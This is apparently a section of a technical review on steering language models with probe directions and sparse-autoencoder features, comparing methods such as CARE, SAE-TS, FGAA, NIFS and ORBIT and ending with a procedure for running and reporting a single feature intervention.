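In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, questions about cause and effect based on text that contradicts common sense, such as a statement that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear classifier recovered the answer that the text supports at least 97% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right in only 35% to 53% of cases.

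Researchers looked for a direction that distinguishes each question from a version with cause and effect swapped. Projecting this direction out near the end of Qwen2.5-7B reduced the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions for the two versions by 96%. Projecting out a random direction had almost no effect. But moving the activation along the direction they found by up to two standard deviations changed answer accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

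Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction but that pushing along it can't switch the answer. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because they tested removing the direction on questions that agree with common sense and pushing along it on questions that contradict common sense. Accuracy could also hide an effect. If a push moved every answer towards "yes", accuracy would stay close to half, because "yes" is correct for 47.5% of the questions. Counting how many answers changed would show whether the push had an effect that accuracy missed.

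Replacing the whole activation at the last token with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the model's wrong answers. This result is weaker than it seems because the questions have only two possible answers, and an activation so close to the output may already encode the answer to the question it came from.

The format of the question mattered much more. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 26% of the questions that contradict common sense when asked directly whether one thing caused another, and on 99% when asked to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The information therefore does reach the output in the second format. A direction that fails to drive a yes-or-no answer may still drive another kind of answer, as with the first green feature, though Ding and Zhang didn't test whether the arrow answers depend on the same direction.

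### The small part of a concept vector that changes answers

The J-lens allows a more direct comparison between what an activation contains and what the model acts on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to split a concept's vector into a part that J-lens vectors can express and a remainder. To get each concept's vector, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They approximated this vector by a positively weighted sum of 16 J-lens vectors. The sum, called the J-space part, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

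They repeated the experiment in which the model thinks of an item and names it, this time rescaling all edits to the same size. They also ran a similar split on 90 two-hop questions. For each unstated intermediate, such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. This split used 25 J-lens vectors, which covered 10–15% of the variance.

| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-hop question: new answer first |
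|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their unedited values. This tests whether the remainder works by causing later layers to write the concept back into J-space. The swap's effect nearly disappeared, so most of it seems to depend on that writing back.

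Over 90% of the variance that distinguishes one concept from another in these vectors lies in the remainder, so a classifier may well detect the concept as reliably from the remainder as from the J-space part. If so, the remainder is a correlate in the sense used here, at least for naming the concept and reasoning about it. It may still drive other behavior, such as continuing a text in the same style.

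### How much follows from the definition

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that, given how J-lens vectors are defined, their influence on the model's output is unsurprising. The algebra shows how much of the first result this definition could explain.

The concept vector x is the sum of its J-space part, x_J, and a remainder, x_R. As before, ⟨v_q, x_R⟩ estimates the average change in the logit of token q from adding x_R. When a sum of vectors fits x as closely as possible, the remainder is orthogonal to every vector in the sum, and the fitting method used here approximates this. The remainder's average effect is therefore close to zero by construction for the 16 words that make up x_J, which presumably include the concept's name.

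Rescaling both parts to the same length widens the gap between their effects. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, so its length is about 0.25 times that of the whole vector, while the remainder's is about 0.97 times. Rescaling therefore enlarges the J-space part 3.8 times as much as the remainder. The comparison shows the effect of each direction per unit length, not what each part contributes at its natural size.

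So the contrast between 59% and 5% is roughly what we would expect from the definition. The result is still informative because it shows that the approximation holds for edits large enough to change an answer. But it can't show that J-space is special compared with other directions that strongly affect the output. To test this, one could make the same split with SAE features that have high output scores, or with the directions that J amplifies most, which have no word attached to them. If those worked equally well, influence on the output would explain the result without any special role for words.

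This objection applies less to the two-hop result, because the experimenters swap one word and count another. Exchanging China for France should make the model more likely to say "France", but the definition doesn't imply that the model will then name the French capital. The objection could still apply, since a sum of 25 J-lens vectors could include some for the answer. The earlier finding that intermediate swaps take effect before answer swaps is evidence against this in Claude.

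Holding the coordinates fixed tests whether an effect passes through them, not only how large it is. But this is a drastic edit because it fixes many coordinates at every position and layer. Fixing an equal number of unrelated J-lens coordinates would show how much of the drop from 28% to 6% comes from the restriction itself.

The definition also doesn't predict when a J-lens vector will have no effect. Gurnee and colleagues added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message and asked the model about an injected thought. The model didn't mention lightning until it had to name the thought. If the vector had only pushed the model to output the word, the word would have been more likely to appear elsewhere in the answer too.

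### Directions that hold across settings

A label can also be right for one set of texts and wrong for another. Both green features were most active on code, so the examples could not show which one was about green in general. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with directions from labelled examples instead of a dictionary. The researchers arranged the training data so that the concept nearly always appeared with something irrelevant, then reversed the pairing in the test data.

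In one task, the concept was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In the training data, 95% of singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of plural subjects were followed by a relative clause, so a direction that appeared to detect number could actually be detecting the relative clause.

Their method, CARE, learns one direction w₀ that all settings share and, for each setting z, a residual w_z at right angles to it. Both have length one, and the concept is judged from

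⟨w₀, h⟩ + ⟨w_z, h⟩ + b

where b is a constant. One can use the shared direction alone when the setting is unknown. Karlekar and colleagues scored detection and steering separately. The steering ratio compares the probability of the original continuation with that of the opposite one after the edit, so a value below 1 means that the opposite has become more likely. These are the results for layer 10 of GPT-2:

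| Direction | Same pairing: accuracy | Same pairing: ratio | Reversed pairing: accuracy | Reversed pairing: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93.3% | 1.68 | 6.0% | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 19.2 | 19.2% | 27.8 |
| CARE, shared only | 99.4% | 7.00 | 84.5% | 11.2 |
| CARE, shared and residual | 99.7% | 1.90 | 85.9% | 3.71 |

The difference of means detected relative clauses almost exclusively, since its accuracy fell from 93% to 6% when the pairing changed. Yet in the reversed test, it was the only one of the four directions that made the opposite verb form more likely. The shared CARE direction detected number well but steered poorly in both tests.

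A direction can detect a feature poorly and still steer it well. Suppose the direction is (0.9, 0.4), where the first coordinate tracks the relative clause and varies between −10 and 10, and the second tracks number and varies between −5 and 5. A plural subject in a simple phrase, at (−10, 5), gives a reading of −9 + 2 = −7, which looks singular because the first coordinate outweighs the second. But if the layers that determine the verb use only the second coordinate, adding the direction still pushes them towards a plural verb.

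In 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data, one of the two CARE versions was significantly the most accurate detector. For steering, CARE was best in 19 combinations and the difference of means was best in the other 11. On 400 prompts from a different safety dataset, the shared direction detected harmful requests in Gemma 2B with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative.

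On the same prompts, a refusal direction from earlier work steered nearly as strongly as CARE but had a detection accuracy of exactly 50%. This figure may understate how well the direction detects. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a classifier scores 50% whenever its threshold puts every prompt on the same side, even if the readings for the two groups hardly overlap. A threshold-free measure, like the one Galeone and colleagues used, would show whether the direction fails to track the concept or only needs a different threshold.

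## Predicting and reducing side effects

Researchers usually find a feature's side effects by steering with it and testing the model, which is slow when a dictionary has tens of thousands of features. Some have tried to use easily computed statistics to predict which features will steer well. Others replace the decoder direction with one built from measured effects, or change how several edits combine.

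### Screening features before steering

Ong and colleagues forecast how steering one behaviour affects another. Duan tried to predict two general properties of single SAE features: stability (how consistent a feature's effect on the logits is across contexts) and collateral spread (how many downstream features change, relative to the size of that effect). The study covered 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each decoder direction with α = 1 at the last token of 48-token passages from Wikipedia. The predictors, all computed before steering, came from four families:

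- Decoder geometry covers the lengths of the decoder and encoder directions, the angle between them, and crowding. Crowding is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between a feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours.
- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the feature is active.
- Co-activation statistics describe which other features are active at the same time.
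- The direct-logit footprint is the decoder direction multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Its size and its concentration on a few tokens both serve as predictors.

Duan fitted a regression on four fifths of the features and used it to rank the rest. When the regression had no information about activation strength, its ranking correlated with measured stability at 0.40 (Gemma) to 0.59 (Pythia), and with the number of downstream features that changed at 0.38 to 0.63. In the three smaller models, a feature's frequency alone gave correlations of at most 0.14.

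Some of the success in Llama may come from differences in the length of that SAE's decoder directions. At α = 1, a longer direction makes a larger edit, which pushes more downstream features past a fixed threshold. The length of the decoder direction had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the effect on the logits.

The best single predictor differed between models. Crowding best predicted the number of changed features in GPT-2 (0.47), and the size of the direct-logit footprint did so in Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46). The best predictor of stability was crowding in Pythia (−0.36), the length of the encoder direction in Gemma (0.35) and the length of the decoder direction in Llama (0.37).

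Duan then tested whether the predictions could be used to choose features. A regression trained on some features ranked the others, and Duan steered 25 to 32 features from the top of the ranking ("clean") and 25 to 32 from the bottom ("messy") on new passages. Stability here ignores the sign of each effect. Higher stability and lower spread are better, but spread can be compared only within a model.

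| Model | Stability: clean | Stability: messy | Spread: clean | Spread: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The clean group was significantly better on both stability and spread in GPT-2, only on stability in Pythia, and only on spread in Gemma and Llama. The difference in spread is clearest in Llama, where it was 26% lower in the clean group even though both groups affected the logits equally strongly. In Pythia, the clean features also had larger effects, which may explain some of their extra stability.

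Random features are a harder comparison for the clean group than messy features, and they are what someone without a screen would pick. In Gemma, randomly chosen features had a spread of 0.434, almost the same as the clean group's. The clean group's advantage in spread over random features was not significant in GPT-2 either (p = 0.08), though it was significantly better in stability. The screen is therefore better at identifying features to avoid than at finding unusually clean ones.

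The results also depend on the strength of the edit and on the dictionary. When Duan doubled α to 2 in GPT-2, the clean group kept its advantage in stability but lost the one in spread. These are weak edits, given that Louapre needed a coefficient of 8.5 to make a similar Llama model talk about the Eiffel Tower. When Duan switched to a Llama SAE with four times as many features, the regression still predicted side effects, but the screen now improved stability instead of spread. A screen fitted to one dictionary may therefore not work on another, even for the same model.

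### How much steering a feature needs

Crowding also helps predict how large a coefficient a feature needs. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, selected 75 to 300 features per model and layer that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text. They steered each feature at coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the smallest that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The table shows the correlation between this coefficient and the average similarity of a feature's decoder direction to its 50 nearest neighbours, excluding features that never reached the threshold.

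| Model | Layer | Depth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 92% | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 47% | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 72% | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 50% | about 0.01 |

Features in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed less steering. In Qwen, crowding did not predict how much steering the responding features needed, and the features that never reached the threshold tended to be in more crowded neighbourhoods, the opposite of what results from the other models would suggest.

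The correlations describe a ranking and cannot be used to choose a coefficient. A regression on the same statistics explained almost none of the variation in the coefficient, partly because the grid was coarse. Of the 88 features that responded at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 87 needed a coefficient of exactly 2, 3 or 5.

Khan and colleagues argue that steering along d also moves the activation along the directions of neighbouring features, so a smaller α is enough when those neighbours also promote refusal. As evidence, they report that the neighbours of easily steered features were more closely aligned with a "refusal direction" (0.129 compared with 0.038). But that direction is the average of the selected features' decoder directions, so a feature close to other selected features could score well even if those neighbours don't cause refusals.

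The explanation fits Duan's result for GPT-2, where steering along crowded directions changed more downstream features. The same spread that Duan counts as a side effect may make a feature easy to steer. Crowded features may not have worse side effects in use, however, because they also need smaller edits. For example, if a crowded feature causes 15 units of disturbance per unit of α and needs α = 2, while an isolated one causes 10 and needs α = 5, the crowded feature causes less total disturbance (30 units versus 50). Khan and colleagues left off-target effects for later work, and Duan used the same α for every feature, so neither study shows which kind of feature has worse side effects in use.

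The two studies also agree that co-activation is of little use by itself. Its correlation with stability in GPT-2 was only 0.03. Khan and colleagues found no reliable relationship between co-activation and the coefficient, although in one setting most of their features were never active on the small set of texts they used to measure co-activation.

### When examples disagree about the direction

When a direction is made from contrasting prompts, disagreement among the individual examples can also be a warning sign. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested steering for 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. Each steering vector was the average activation difference over 250 pairs of examples. Steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of test prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

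Two statistics of the training activations predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. One was the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final steering vector. The other was how well the positive and negative examples separated along that vector, measured by the distance between their averages relative to their spread. Steering worked better and backfired on fewer prompts when either statistic was high.

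Agreement among training examples can be a misleading guide to how well a vector steers when the prompt format changes. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the activation differences agree so closely that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector, but the vectors steered no better overall. The examples may have agreed partly because they all contained similar instructions. Across the seven formats tested, vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet the formats tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. The thesis suggests that the behaviours that steer unreliably are not represented along a single direction, in which case better training prompts would not help much.

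Researchers can use all of these statistics to rank candidate directions before steering with them. But the statistics are averages over contexts or properties of the whole dictionary, so they cannot predict how steering will affect a particular prompt.

### SAE-targeted steering

One can measure the effects of many steering directions and use the results to build a new one, instead of looking for features whose decoder directions already work well. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) introduced this approach as SAE-TS in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They noticed that steering with a feature often increases the activations of other features more than its own. For example, one Gemma feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years.

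Their method has five steps:

1. Collect 50,000 directions to steer with. For Gemma 2 2B, Chalnev and colleagues used decoder directions from a large SAE at layer 12.
2. Choose a strength for each direction that raises the model's cross-entropy by 0.5, so that every direction disturbs the model's predictions about equally.
3. Generate short texts with and without steering, run them back through the model and a smaller SAE, and average each feature's activation. The differences between the two averages form a list y, with one entry per SAE feature.
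4. Fit a linear map that predicts y from the steering direction x, scaled to unit length:

   ŷ = xM + b

5. Build the vector for a target feature j from its column of M, written M_j, and then scale it to unit length:

   s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

M_j/‖M_j‖ is the unit vector with the largest predicted effect on feature j. The formula has no explicit penalty for changing other features, but Chalnev and colleagues think step 2 introduces one. Suppose two directions raise the target equally per unit of strength, but one reaches the cross-entropy limit at a strength of 20 and the other at 40. In the training data, the first will have half the second's effect on the target, so the map will predict a larger effect for the second.

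They also tried solving for a vector that raises the target and leaves every other feature unchanged, using the pseudoinverse of M. This worked much worse, with an average score of 0.12 compared with 0.36 for the formula above. The SAE has 16,384 features but the steering vector has only 2,304 coordinates, so no vector can control all the features separately.

The term with b corrects for changes that steering tends to cause regardless of direction. The largest entries of b belong to features that are active on a large share of tokens, including some that respond to the start of the text. Subtracting this term initially produced text that the grader, a language model, rated as more coherent than unsteered text. Chalnev and colleagues suspect this may be an artefact, because the subtraction also added proper nouns to nearly every text, and the grader may have given higher scores to text containing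 them.

They scored the method on nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger, by multiplying a grade for the topic by a grade for coherence, each between 0 and 1. At each method's best strength, the average score rose from 0.129 with plain decoder directions to 0.360 with SAE-TS on Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.218 to 0.338 on Gemma 2 9B. The London feature contributed a lot to the gain on the smaller model, since steering with its decoder direction almost never made the model mention London. Without that topic, the smaller model's averages are 0.144 with decoder directions and 0.338 with SAE-TS.

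A variant that needs less compute applies one fixed rotation to every decoder direction, including those of features not used to fit the map. It scored 0.312 on the smaller model. This suggests that decoder directions differ systematically from effective steering directions, although the variant also subtracts the term with b, which could account for some of the improvement.

In these tests on 2024 models, SAE-TS produced the topic more coherently than decoder steering did. The scores cover only 32-token continuations of the words "I think" and don't measure whether SAE-TS changes other behaviours.

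### Feature guided activation additions

SAE-TS needs someone to choose a target feature, and a concept may have no single matching feature or several. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, choose the targets from examples instead. Their method, FGAA, encodes texts with and without the desired behaviour and subtracts the average feature activations of the second group from those of the first. It then discards features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and features that respond mainly to the start of the text, and keeps only the largest positive and negative differences. This gives a list of target changes, v, which the map from SAE-TS turns into a steering vector:

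s = Mv/‖Mv‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

SAE-TS is the special case in which v contains a single feature. Soo and colleagues repeated the test on the nine topics with all four methods:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Contrast vector | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 |

FGAA performed best on eight topics in the smaller model but on only four in the larger one, where the plain contrast vector performed best on three. Soo and colleagues also tuned the number of features FGAA keeps, a setting the other methods do not have.

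They tested side effects on Gemma 2 2B with a few questions from each MMLU subject and with perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. At strengths up to about 40, the decoder direction raised perplexity more than the other methods did. Beyond 40, perplexity climbed for all of them. MMLU scores stayed near the baseline below a strength of 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. The other methods' advantage over the decoder direction in preserving general ability therefore disappears at roughly 40 to 50.

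That limit is low compared with the strengths that give the best topic scores. In Chalnev and colleagues' experiment, which used the same model, layer and vector length as the MMLU tests, the best strength for London was 100. At 160, the steered model wrote almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. The MMLU tests covered three other topics, so the London vector might have a different limit. But a strength chosen only for its topic score could easily be high enough to remove much of the model's general ability.

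### Denoising a contrast vector and adding neighbours

An SAE can also filter accidental differences, such as wording, out of a contrast vector without the map from SAE-TS. To denoise the vector, one encodes both groups of examples, keeps the k features that best distinguish them, and adds up their decoder directions:

v = the sum of z̄_j d_j over features typical of the desired behaviour − the same sum over features typical of the opposite

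Here z̄_j is the average activation of feature j on its own group of examples.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that selecting the top-ranked features can leave out others that steer well. SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, and some of these may score poorly on the ranking statistic. In one test, they replaced the lower half of the selected features with random ones from further down the ranking, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original.

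Their remedy, NIFS, works down the ranking and selects each core feature along with its neighbours, the candidates whose decoder directions are most similar to its own, until it has k features. It multiplies each neighbour's coefficient by its highest cosine similarity to any core feature, so less similar neighbours get less weight. The table shows the percentage of successful outputs when the ranking uses differences in average activation. In the knowledge task, the model has to choose between a supplied passage and what it learned in training.

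| Model and task | Contrast vector | Denoised | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 63.6 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 45.0 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, less toxic text | 67.9 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 60.3 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 42.5 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, less toxic text | 70.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

Denoising helped in five of the six cases, sometimes by more than 10 points. Adding neighbours usually helped less, with gains of 0.02 to 4.5 points across four ways of ranking features and a median of about 1.2. On Gemma-3-12B, adding neighbours improved 11 of 12 results.

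The study compares methods that combine many features but doesn't test them against a single decoder direction. It varied the number of neighbours per core feature, and steering became less effective when there were too many. It didn't vary the steering strength, so it doesn't show at what strength the gains would disappear. Its only check for side effects was a fluency score. Adding neighbours barely changed this score, but denoising had already lowered it from 4.37 to 3.98 on the Llama sentiment task.

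Cosine similarity did not reliably identify relevant neighbours. When steering Gemma toward less toxic text, a feature for anger had neighbours for profanity and negative emotions, with similarities of about 0.2. A feature for differing perspectives in relationships had neighbours for women's health at work (0.54) and programming errors (0.44). The weighting rule gives the apparently irrelevant neighbours more influence, relative to their original coefficients, than the relevant ones. Khan and colleagues' explanation raises the same concern, because similar directions reduce the steering needed only if they promote the same behaviour.

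### Combining several edits

Steering several behaviours at once usually means adding their vectors. One behaviour can dominate if its vector is much longer than the others, and vectors that point in partly opposite directions partly cancel. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (*ORBIT*, 2026) found a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the directions for a concise tone and an expert tone in Llama-3.2-3B, and they propose replacing the sum with a single rotation. Their directions come from contrasting prompts, not from a dictionary.

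ORBIT first assigns each attribute two axes: the average difference between its positive and negative examples, and the main remaining direction in which those differences vary. It combines the axes of all the attributes into one subspace and finds an orthonormal basis for it. The attributes share this subspace, and their own directions can still overlap. At each generated token, the method then edits the input to every attention and MLP block as follows:

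1. Take the inner product of the activation with each attribute's main axis. If it is negative, the attribute counts as missing, with a weight equal to the size of the negative value.
2. Add up the main axes of the missing attributes, multiplied by their weights, and scale the sum to unit length. The result is the target direction, t.
3. Split the activation into the part inside the subspace, h_in, and the part at right angles to it.
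4. Replace h_in with ‖h_in‖t and leave the other part unchanged.

ORBIT's edit preserves the activation's length and its component orthogonal to the subspace, but not the other information inside the subspace. For example, an activation might have the component (−3, 4) in the plane formed by one attribute's two axes. This component has length 5 and the attribute is missing, so ORBIT replaces it with (5, 0) and loses whatever the second coordinate encoded.

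The rotation also does not guarantee that every missing attribute will appear. Suppose the readings for concise and expert are −3 and −1, and their axes, a and b, have the cosine similarity of −0.45 found in Llama. The target direction is then proportional to 3a + b, whose inner product with b is 3 × (−0.45) + 1 = −0.35, so the activation still points away from the expert tone after the rotation.

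Other features can still change in later layers even if the part of the activation outside the subspace is left unchanged, for the same reasons that they can with orthogonal steering vectors. The version with the best results also shifts the activation after rotating it, to help where h_in is small, and this shift changes the activation's length.

ORBIT strengthened hard-to-steer traits more than added vectors did. Ghasemi and colleagues steered three traits at a time, chosen from five that included deception, humour and empathy, in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A language model graded each trait from 0 to 10. The average grade was about 1.9 without steering, 1.8 to 2.3 with added vectors, and 3.2 to 3.8 with ORBIT. For combinations of three conversational tones, ORBIT scored slightly below added vectors in two of the three models. In the 3B Llama, accuracy on six short benchmarks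 mostly stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model's.

Averages over many answers don't show how often a combination fails. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered two traits at once in the same Llama model, 57% of the targeted traits improved in individual answers, compared with 17% for a rival method that uses a trained classifier. Even with the better method, at least one trait did not improve in many answers.

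### Running and reporting one feature intervention

For a single SAE feature, these findings suggest the following procedure:

1. **Screen with the dictionary you will use.** Measure stability and collateral spread for a sample of its features and fit the predictors to those. The best predictor differed between Duan's models, and a wider dictionary for the same model changed which measure the screen improved.
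2. **Check what the feature writes.** Steer with it, encode the generated text and list the features that rise most. The month feature that produced years would fail this check despite an accurate label.
3. **Sweep the coefficient for each feature.** Crowding can suggest which features to try at low strengths first, but Khan and colleagues could not predict the coefficient itself. Report the coefficient with the activation norm, the layer and the tokens edited.
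4. **Measure general ability at every strength in the sweep.** Soo and colleagues found losses from a strength of about 40 to 50, while the best London score in the SAE-TS experiment came at 100.
5. **Compare with randomly chosen features from the same SAE, matched on the size of their effect.** In Gemma, Duan's clean features had less collateral spread than the messy ones but no less than random ones. In Pythia, the clean features also had larger effects, which made the comparison harder to interpret.
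6. **Report stability and collateral spread separately.** Three of Duan's four models improved on only one of them, and a combined score would hide which one.
7. **Report how many prompts moved the wrong way, along with the average effect.** Steering vectors for Llama 2 had a positive effect on average but backfired on about a third of prompts.
8. **Include the plain decoder direction when testing a constructed one.** Give both the same strength sweep and the same tests of unrelated behaviour. SAE-TS and FGAA beat decoder directions on topic and coherence, but neither score would reveal a change in the model's political answers or its refusals.
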